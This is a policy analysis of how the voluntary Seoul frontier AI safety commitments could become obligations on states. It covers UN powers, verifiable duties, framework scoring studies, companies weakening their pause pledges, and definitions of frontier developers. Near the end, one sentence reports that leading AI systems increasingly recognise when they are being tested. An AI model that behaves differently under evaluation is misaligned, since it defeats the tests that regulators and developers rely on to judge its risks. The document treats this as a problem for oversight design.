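# Turning voluntary AI company commitments into obligations on states

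## The Seoul commitments, the United Nations and the gap between them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) are voluntary promises by AI companies to manage severe risks from their most advanced models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, six months after the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The central promise is to publish a safety framework, which is a company's own policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks, and on when it would stop.

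Companies made the Seoul commitments, but the United Nations writes its resolutions and treaties for states. Wording such as "organisations will" does not fit naturally in those texts, so putting the commitments into one means rewriting them as actions that states or the UN itself can take. There are three main options. States could accept a duty to require safety frameworks from the developers they are responsible for. They could report to one another on what those developers do. Or a UN body could formally recognise the companies' own pledges.

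### What the companies promised

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), that day's press release, lists 16 signatories. Nine are US companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined in February 2025, according to the news service MLex (2025): Nvidia and Magic AI from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.ai from China. The twenty signatories are based in only six countries, and fourteen of them are American or Chinese.

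*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA archive copy, 2024) is a short text that opens with a promise to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. It then lists existing good practices, including red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) and protecting unreleased model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. The rest consists of three "outcomes" in eight numbered paragraphs, plus a few definitions. The whole text covers only frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced existing models.

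Outcome 1 (paragraphs I to V) covers risk management. The companies promise to assess risks across a model's life, set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, set out what they will do if a model crosses one, and keep investing in their ability to do all this. The strongest promise in the text is in paragraph IV, where the companies agree not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can keep its risks below the thresholds. Outcome 2 (paragraph VI) covers accountability inside the company, including who is responsible and with what resources. Outcome 3 covers transparency. The companies promise to publish how they carry out the other commitments, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive detail (paragraph VII), and to explain what part, if any, governments, academics and other outsiders play in checking them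 (paragraph VIII).

The commitments are explicitly voluntary and not legally binding, with no monitoring body or penalty. Because the science is still developing, the companies' approaches to the eight paragraphs "may evolve in the future", provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. A company that loosened a threshold and explained why would arguably still be keeping its commitments. This flexibility makes sense because methods of measuring risk go out of date quickly, but it also makes breaches hard to identify and would be hard to write into law.

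The promise to publish is easier to check, and not all companies have kept it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published a framework about nine months after the deadline.

Some of the people who welcomed the text in May 2024 expected law to follow. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said in the UK government's release that the voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, thought it helped lay a foundation for domestic regulation. Both had rules for companies in mind, and turning the promises into duties between states is a further step.

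Governments signed separate texts in Seoul. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces a general statement on cooperation by the leaders of ten countries and the European Union. A day later, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. These are political statements too. Neither China nor the United Arab Emirates signed the leaders' declaration, although companies from both had signed the company text. All of these countries are UN members, which is a large part of the UN's appeal here.

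### What a UN text can do

The General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, can discuss almost anything but has very little power to impose obligations. Under Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, it "may make recommendations" to the members. A state that votes for a resolution but ignores its recommendation has not, by that alone, broken a legal duty. CRIN, a children's rights organisation, notes in its guide to the Assembly that the UN's own budget is an exception.

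Recommendations can still contribute to customary international law, the unwritten law that forms when states follow a practice and accept it as legally required. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, treated states' adoption of the Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations as a sign that they accepted its content as law. That ruling came 16 years after the declaration, so this route is unreliable for a drafter who needs obligations quickly.

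According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, most resolutions pass without a vote, after informal negotiation. When there is a vote, a simple majority is enough on most subjects, while recommendations on peace and security need two thirds. States without a frontier developer could therefore outvote the few that have one, but they would only get a recommendation that the states it concerned had opposed and had no duty to follow.

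Security Council decisions, by contrast, bind UN members, who agree under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter to accept and carry them out. But under Article 27, a decision on anything other than procedure needs nine of the fifteen votes, including those of the five permanent members. In practice this gives China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States a veto each, and three of those five have Seoul signatories on their territory.

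A treaty binds the states that join it and usually no others. It can impose duties, with deadlines and procedures for settling disputes, but each state decides whether to join. If a treaty on safety frameworks made each state responsible for the companies headquartered there, and the United States and China stayed out, it would miss fourteen of the twenty Seoul signatories.

The Assembly can also create new bodies within the UN, and it has created two for AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, set up a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and write an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies and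 others discuss cooperation on AI, including safety but not military uses. Its co-chairs write a summary, but the resolution gives the Dialogue no power to bind anyone. Delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, attended the first session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 and heard the panel's preliminary report. The next session is in New York on 3–4 May 2027.

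That second session has a harder task, because its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas". *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) explains that these will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation from which both bodies come. A proposal about safety frameworks could enter through this process, but it would compete with other priorities. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the consultations before the Geneva session, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power, skills and institutions) first, while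 most other groups put safety first. It also reports that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session. The Assembly can extend that mandate at the 2027 review.

### Why the duty lands on states

International law seldom applies to companies directly, for historical and practical reasons. States make treaties with each other, and the International Court of Justice hears cases only between states. Companies have no vote in the UN General Assembly. More importantly, the tools that can compel a company to act (statutes, inspectors, fines, licences) belong to national governments. Even when the Security Council puts a company on a sanctions list, member states have to freeze the assets.

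The usual technique is to oblige states to control the private actors within their reach. Climate law is the most developed recent example. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice confirmed that states have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate system. The Court also read the Paris Agreement as requiring domestic measures that cover "activities carried out by private actors", a passage that CWRRR's legal commentary *The ICJ Says Climate Action is a Legal Duty for All Countries* highlights. Private emitters do not have to be parties to the Agreement for this to work. Because the opinion concerns the environment, negotiators can use it as a model for AI but cannot cite it as proof that states already have the same duty to prevent harm from AI.

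How demanding such a duty is depends on whether it is an obligation of conduct or an obligation of result, a distinction that will come up whenever states discuss the wording. An obligation of conduct requires a state to make adequate efforts. An obligation of result requires it to bring about a stated outcome, and the state breaches it if that outcome is missing, however hard it tried. The duty to prevent environmental harm is an obligation of conduct. In the Court's words, a state "cannot be under an obligation to succeed, whatever the circumstances". Adequate effort, which lawyers call due diligence, means adopting suitable rules and enforcing them with some vigilance. The standard varies with a state's capabilities, and the Court called it stringent for climate change.

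Suppose a frontier developer releases a model without a safety framework, and the model causes serious harm. Under an obligation of conduct, the host state (the state answerable for that developer) has met its duty if it had a law requiring frameworks and a regulator that actively enforced it, even though the developer broke the law and people were hurt. If the host state had instead guaranteed that every frontier developer would have a published framework, it would be in breach as soon as one developer lacked one, even with an active regulator.

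Real provisions often do not fit neatly into one type. The law firm A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis* gives a duty to adopt national policies as an example of an obligation of result, since a state either has adopted them or has not. The Court warned that the line between the two types is not absolute and that neither is automatically more onerous. A duty to require safety frameworks would probably combine both. The state would either have the law or not, but its enforcement would be judged by effort, and harm alone would not put it in breach.

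### One promise, rewritten three ways

The table shows what becomes of the central Seoul promise, shortened to one sentence, under each of the three options.

| Version | Draft sentence | If a developer publishes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Organisations will publish a safety framework. | The company has broken a promise that has no legal force. |
| Host-state duty | Each host state shall require its frontier developers to publish a safety framework. | The host state is in breach if it has no such requirement or fails to enforce it. |
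| State reporting | Each host state shall report every year on whether its frontier developers have published a safety framework. | The host state has to report the gap, and is in breach only if it does not. |
| UN recognition | The General Assembly welcomes the undertaking by frontier developers to publish a safety framework. | Nobody is in breach. |

The wording uses "shall" on the assumption that it would be part of a treaty. In a General Assembly resolution, the same sentences would begin "calls upon each host state to", and a state that did nothing would only have ignored a recommendation.

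The eight signatories without a framework in 2025 illustrate how the three options differ. Under a host-state duty, their governments would have had to explain why there was no law, or why nobody had enforced it. Under a reporting duty, each government would have had to report the missing framework to other states, which would have been uncomfortable but left the company free to carry on. Under recognition, the Assembly would have welcomed a promise that the eight had not kept, and nothing would have changed for them.

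However, recognition is the only version that keeps all of the companies' promise, including the pledge not to build a model whose risks they cannot contain. A host-state duty replaces the promise with national law, which may be stricter or much weaker than the Seoul text, depending on what the treaty requires and what each parliament passes.

The companies' Seoul commitments already give governments a role that a treaty drafter can build on. Three of the eight paragraphs mention "home governments", meaning the governments of the countries where developers have their headquarters. Under paragraph I, companies should consider the results of evaluations as appropriate, including those by their home governments. Under paragraph VII, they share with trusted actors, including home governments, details that they cannot make public. Paragraph II, the most useful for a negotiator, provides for home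 governments to give input on risk thresholds and adds that the thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". If the United States, for example, joined a treaty that contained thresholds, the eleven signatories headquartered there would already have accepted that their own thresholds should match.

These provisions give little basis for obligations on states. Most are qualified by "should" or "as appropriate", and they describe only what companies will do for governments. A home government therefore breaks no promise in the Seoul text if it declines to evaluate a model, offers no view on thresholds and never asks for the confidential details.

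## Sorting the Seoul promises by what a state could require

A government can enforce a requirement only if its officials can tell whether a company has met it. The Seoul promises vary a great deal in how easily they can be checked. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework, but the promise to invest enough in safety can't be checked because the text gives no amount. Some paragraphs also combine facts an inspector could verify with the company's opinion of its own work, and a drafter has to separate the two.

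The table follows the order of the text, starting with the promise to publish. The second column completes the sentence "Each host state shall require its frontier developers to ...". The last column gives wording from the company text, as AGORA reproduces it, that would give the duty little force if a drafter copied it.

| What companies promise | Matching duty | What an authority could check | Words that would empty it |
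|---|---|---|---|
| Opening: publish a safety framework | publish a framework by a fixed date and keep it public | Whether the document exists and covers the listed topics | "may evolve in the future" |
| I: assess risks across a model's life | assess risks before deployment and at named points in training | Dated records and test reports | "as appropriate" (twice) |
| II: set thresholds for intolerable risk and watch for breaches | set thresholds that a test can measure, and run the test | Whether each threshold has a test, and the results | "deemed intolerable" (by nobody in particular), "as appropriate" |
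| III: explain how safeguards will keep risks within thresholds | describe the safeguards for each threshold, including security for unreleased weights | Whether every threshold has a safeguard, and security audits | "robust", "such as" |
| IV: set out what happens at a threshold, and stop if nothing reduces the risk | write down who decides and how, and stop above the threshold | The procedure and the record of each decision | "only if they assess that", "in the extreme" |
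| V: keep investing in all of this | report safety staff and spending every year | The figures | "continually", "as needed" |
| VI: assign roles, responsibilities and resources | name the people responsible and their powers | Appointments, minutes and interviews with staff | "sufficient" |
| VII: publish how they do all this, and share the rest with trusted actors | publish a report and give the authority the full version | The differences between the two versions | "disproportionate", "as appropriate" |
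| VIII: explain what part outsiders play | disclose who outside the company tested what | The statement, by asking the outsiders it names | "if at all" |

### Phrases that hand the decision back

"As appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs. It does little harm in a voluntary pledge, but in a treaty it could undo the duty. If states agreed that each of them "shall, as appropriate, require" risk assessments during training, a government that never required one could reply that it had never found this appropriate. If the phrase kept qualifying the assessments themselves, companies would decide when they were appropriate. Firmer wording can still be flexible, and some companies already use it. Naver has committed to re-evaluating its models every three months or when performance increases sixfold, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray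 and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of twelve company frameworks.

In paragraph VIII, companies promise to explain how, "if at all", they involve outsiders. A company that involves none can keep this promise by saying so. The paragraph works well enough as a disclosure rule, but it doesn't commit companies to letting outsiders in. A state that wants outside testing has to write that duty separately.

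Three of the four uses of "as appropriate" concern home governments. Under paragraph I, companies should consider evaluations "as appropriate", including those by "their home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate". Under paragraph II, they should define thresholds "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". Under paragraph VII, they should share unpublished details with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". The remaining reference to home governments, that thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements", is unqualified, but it matters only once governments have an agreement that includes thresholds.

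A state duty would give the national authority the power to require what companies now offer voluntarily. It could demand access for testing, comment on thresholds before they take effect and obtain unpublished details on request. It would need staff who could run the tests and understand the answers, which not every government has.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, reads paragraphs I and VII together and asks what companies should tell whom before a model is finished. A drafter would have to answer with a list of documents and dates. If the authority gets the details only at release, it can react to the model but cannot influence how the company trains it.

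### Sorting the promises

Some promises could become legal requirements with only light editing. A state could require a developer to publish a framework, set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold (part of paragraph IV), name the people responsible for the framework (paragraph VI), publish an account of how it follows the framework (paragraph VII) and disclose which outsiders have tested its models (paragraph VIII). Each of these produces a document or an appointment, which an official can check without judging how dangerous a model is. However, a company could pass these checks with a poor framework and a responsible officer with no influence.

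Paragraphs I to III need a standard before a state can enforce them properly. Thresholds are the clearest example, because "severe" and "intolerable" have no agreed meaning and companies define them differently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine developers, compares the definitions. OpenAI counts harm as severe when thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or when economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's figures are more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion. In the document it wrote to comply with legislation, Anthropic uses more than 50 deaths from one incident or $1 billion, close to the figures in California's law on frameworks, but in its voluntary policy it means something far worse, such as a threat to humanity's existence. All of these definitions would satisfy a treaty that only required "thresholds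 for severe risk".

The figures also leave out how likely the harm is. A one-in-ten chance of a thousand deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of the same number both count as "severe", although the expected number of deaths is 100 in the first case and 0.001 in the second. Stelling and colleagues found no company that expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. A state could require risk assessments and safeguards now, but without agreed tests its officials could not tell whether they were any good.

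The promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model depends on the company's own judgement. Under paragraph IV, companies will continue "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". The company sets the thresholds and assesses the risks, so one that sincerely underestimates them can continue without breaking its promise. Copying the sentence into law would leave that judgement with the company. A state can instead make the decision itself. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department did this in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend its newly released model Fable 5 under an export-control directive that cited national security. The order did not depend on any threshold in a company framework.

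Paragraph V, on continued investment, is also a matter of judgement, because a state can make companies report what they spend, but people could still disagree about whether it is enough.

### What the published frameworks contain

Companies have kept the promise to publish safety frameworks unevenly. Around the February 2025 deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had failed to meet every component of their promise. Meta and xAI now have frameworks. In December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included twelve published frameworks. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices,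 and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, so some counts put the number of missing frameworks at eight and others at six.

Little has changed since. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, still counted twelve companies in March 2026. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had yet to publish a framework. It also found none at Alibaba or DeepSeek. Neither of those two signed the Seoul text, but a duty on states could still cover companies like them.

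METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts how many of the twelve frameworks cover each topic, which gives a rough test of the sorting. All twelve cover accountability, nine contain thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Cohere's has neither kind of halting condition. The counts don't distinguish vague language from precise language.

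Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI assessed how much each company had committed to. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance, with equal weight for each group. They scored every framework on every criterion, from 0% for a topic the company never mentions to 100% for an exemplary treatment, and gave firm commitments more credit than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers produced the first scores and two others reviewed them. Each of the 780 scores has supporting quotations and reasons.

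Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from measures that at least one competitor has already put in writing.

The percentages compare companies with what older and more dangerous industries do, a yardstick the researchers themselves call aspirational, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company has kept 18% of its promises. The researchers also scored documents, not behaviour. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual accompanying report. A company could also earn a good score for having a threshold, even if it set that threshold far too high. The scoring involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came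 third with 24%. The study used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which is no longer in force.

Even so, the detailed scores fit the sorting quite well. On governance, the companies' best practices combined would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. On risk analysis, which includes thresholds, the best practices combined would score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may be a problem of adoption, since banks and airlines have had risk officers and audit departments for decades, while some methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. A law can speed up adoption, but it can do much less where the methods don't exist.

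Risk tolerance, meaning the maximum risk a company is prepared to accept, was among the weakest areas. Meta scored highest, with 22%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities and relied on terms like "meaningful uplift" without explaining what would count as meaningful. OpenAI was a partial exception. One of its thresholds for AI that improves itself is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, which an outsider with access to the data could at least try to measure.

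The scores also support splitting paragraph IV, because companies are much more willing to describe a procedure than to commit in advance to an outcome. Ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or more for setting out how they decide whether a model goes ahead. None scored above 50% for a clear policy of stopping when safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25% or less. Meta's promise to stop applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a similar model from a competitor could remove the obligation. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

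Paragraph VI, on governance, is a good candidate for law if the law requires companies to appoint an executive in charge of risk. All twelve frameworks cover accountability, but eight companies scored zero for having such an executive, and only Anthropic described the post in detail. A state could specify the post in a sentence or two, and a company could fill it within months. A law that only repeated the general words "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" would probably not change what companies do.

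### Evidence from the White House commitments

An earlier set of promises can be checked against companies' conduct as well as their documents. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments down into 30 yes/no questions and looked for answers in the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

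A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had never promised to publish most of what the researchers looked for. Some may have done more than they disclosed, especially on security, where there are good reasons for secrecy. A promise that can be kept without producing public evidence therefore needs an authority with the right to inspect what the company has not disclosed.

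The scores on individual questions are more useful here than the overall scores. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, a question that corresponds to part of Seoul paragraph III. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, the subject of paragraph VII. Both did so through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. The other fourteen had dealings with government, including sales and testimony to Congress, but the researchers did not count these as sharing information about risks.

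Vague promises were also hard to score. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. With answers split almost evenly between yes and no, two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues consider their agreement substantial, and for research it may be, but they also name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion. A regulator who had to defend each decision in court would need that clarity even more than researchers do.

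### How companies have changed their frameworks

A company can also rewrite a voluntary promise, and several have. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions at two companies. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had used an example to define one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research: a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. In the next version, it wrote only "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

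The researchers found no clear justification for these changes, though some revisions correct earlier mistakes and a change on paper may not affect what a company does. Under the Seoul text, companies may change their approach only if they publish their reasons. This is one of the few conditions in the text that an outsider can check, and it would make a good legal duty.

Anthropic did give reasons, and its case is the most instructive. The company published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. It described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and most of the stronger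 safeguards for future models are now recommendations.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high, and more powerful models appeared before such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company alone might be unable to provide the safeguards that more advanced models need, such as security against the most capable state hackers. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

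Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse. They still prefer an honest statement to a promise the company would not have kept, partly because Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place and will now publish a risk report every three to six months. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such pledges as worthless.

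It is arguable whether the change also broke the Seoul commitments, and nobody has the authority to settle the question. Anthropic explained its revision at length, as the text requires for any change in approach. But the core of paragraph IV is a refusal to build what a company cannot make safe, and giving that up looks like more than a change in approach.

According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or voided their pledges to pause by the summer of 2026, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they could support a coordinated slowdown or pause, but only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms everyone could verify. They have not specified what would trigger a pause, what would end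 it or who would decide.

Two of Anthropic's three reasons support rules made by states. A common test would reduce the ambiguity about thresholds, and a rule that covered competitors would remove the competitive disadvantage of stopping first. The same history suggests that a treaty should not oblige states to hold each developer to its own framework without specifying what the framework must contain, because a developer could then reduce its legal duties by editing the document. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between 2 April and 8 July 2026, so a state would also need to know which version applied on which day. At present outsiders can look this up because METR keeps the old versions on its website.

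### What is precise enough to convert

Five duties could go into a text for states now. Each host state would require its frontier developers to:

1. publish a safety framework by a fixed date, keep every earlier version available and give reasons for each change when it takes effect;
2. name a senior officer responsible for following the framework, and say who can overrule that officer;
3. set out who decides what happens when a model reaches a threshold, and keep a record of each decision;
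4. disclose which outside organisations tested a model, when, and with what access;
5. give the national authority the full version of anything they shorten for publication.

States could introduce requirements for thresholds in two steps. They could already require every framework to contain thresholds, each with a named test and a result that counts as a breach. This is consistent with Paragraph II, since the definitions at the end of the Seoul text include the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." States could set the level of acceptable risk only once there is a standard for it. Until then, a developer could comply by setting thresholds so high that no model would ever reach them. The same two steps would work for risk assessments and safeguards, where a state can require the record first and judge its quality once there are agreed tests.

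The promise to stop does not convert into a duty that an official could check. The nearest substitute is to require developers to notify the authority before continuing with a model that has crossed a threshold, and to explain why they want to continue. The state would then decide whether to intervene, using whatever powers its law provides. This duty would still give developers a reason not to find that a model had crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's old policy created the same incentive, because declaring that a model had reached a threshold could have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. A notification duty would therefore work better if someone other than the developer ran the tests.

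## Deciding which developers count and which state answers for them

A treaty that obliges states to require safety frameworks from "frontier developers" has to define which companies count as frontier developers and which state is responsible for each one. If a company falls outside the first definition, or its host state is not in the treaty, the other provisions do not apply to it. A company that wanted to avoid the treaty would probably try to get around these two definitions first.

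### Which developers count

The simplest definition is a list of companies in an annex. Everyone would know which companies were covered, and no official would have to measure anything. But such lists go out of date quickly. The twenty Seoul signatories include Samsung, whose published framework deals with AI on devices, but not DeepSeek, which became China's most valuable AI startup in June 2026 at over $50 billion, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter June 2026* (2026). Adding a company would need the agreement of states, probably including the one that hosts it. The US government has a faster method for domestic purposes. Tanner and colleagues report that an executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models". If a treaty relied on a classified list, other states could hardly check compliance with it.

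Legislators have mostly chosen a figure for training compute instead, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at about 40% of their peak speed would take between eight and nine months to perform them.

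The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A provider can contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains, and the European Commission can designate models itself. California's law on frameworks, SB 53, sets a threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶. It counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original run, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by training in stages. New York's RAISE Act originally used 10²⁶ too, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align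 More Closely with California Law* reports that in March 2026 the state replaced its compute-based definition of a "large frontier developer" with California's revenue threshold of $500 million a year, though a developer must still have trained a "frontier model" to be covered.

In July 2026, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, suggested 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations as a reference point for an international text, according to the Free Press Journal. That range looked much too high five months later, when Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls the disclosure bad news for international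 agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir_Nesov replies that "most" means Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded 10²⁶.

If most of the year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under California's definition, since one large model is enough. But California's duties to publish transparency reports and report safety incidents apply only to frontier models, so most of the year's Claude models would not be covered. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this had already happened with an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A treaty can avoid the problem by using compute to decide which developers it covers, then applying the duties to all their most capable models, regardless of the compute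 used to train them.

A lower compute threshold helps, but not for long. Vladimir_Nesov guesses that the training methods that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third. If that happened every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take just over 10²⁵ in two years and fall below it soon afterwards. Negotiating a treaty could easily take longer than that. In California, a state department will review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes. A California Assembly analysis records that the legislature removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions by regulation, so the legislature has to pass any changes itself. A treaty would need a way to update its definitions faster than its ordinary amendment procedure allows.

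Verification is another weakness. Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so another government would have to rely on the company's figure or the host state's assurance. The Californian review must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered, and treaty negotiators should do the same.

Anthropic (2026) now recommends 10²⁵, in a policy framework written mainly for the US government. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that a bill based on the same figure would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). This is a fair criticism of 10²⁵ on its own, since the cost of reaching it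 keeps falling. But Anthropic's framework covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These financial tests are easy to audit and spare small companies, but they measure the size of a business, not the danger of its models. A revenue test alone would miss a state-funded institute, or a startup that has raised billions and sold little. The spending test covers some of these cases, though it too can take effect late. According to You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, the year it published the first safety framework, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. California also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. Otherwise, a developer could avoid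 the revenue test by putting its models into a subsidiary that earns nothing.

A capability test would best fit the treaty's purpose. The Seoul text already has one, since it covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced. Read strictly, that could mean only the single best model in the world, and the frontier moves with every release. Somebody would also have to test a model before knowing whether the rules apply to it, so developers would have a reason to avoid testing. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

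Compute therefore works best as a trigger, with a capability test for the models it misses. A definition along these lines could read:

> "Frontier developer" means a person that, together with its affiliates, (a) has trained or begun to train a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁵ operations, and earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development; or (b) has a model that matches, in agreed tests, the most capable models of developers under (a).

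Part (b) would cover a small laboratory with an unusually capable model. States would also have to decide who may invoke part (b). If only the host state could, that state might protect its own company by not doing so, but a rival could abuse an unrestricted right. As a compromise, any party could raise a case, and the host state would have to answer with test results.

### Five ways to tie a developer to a state

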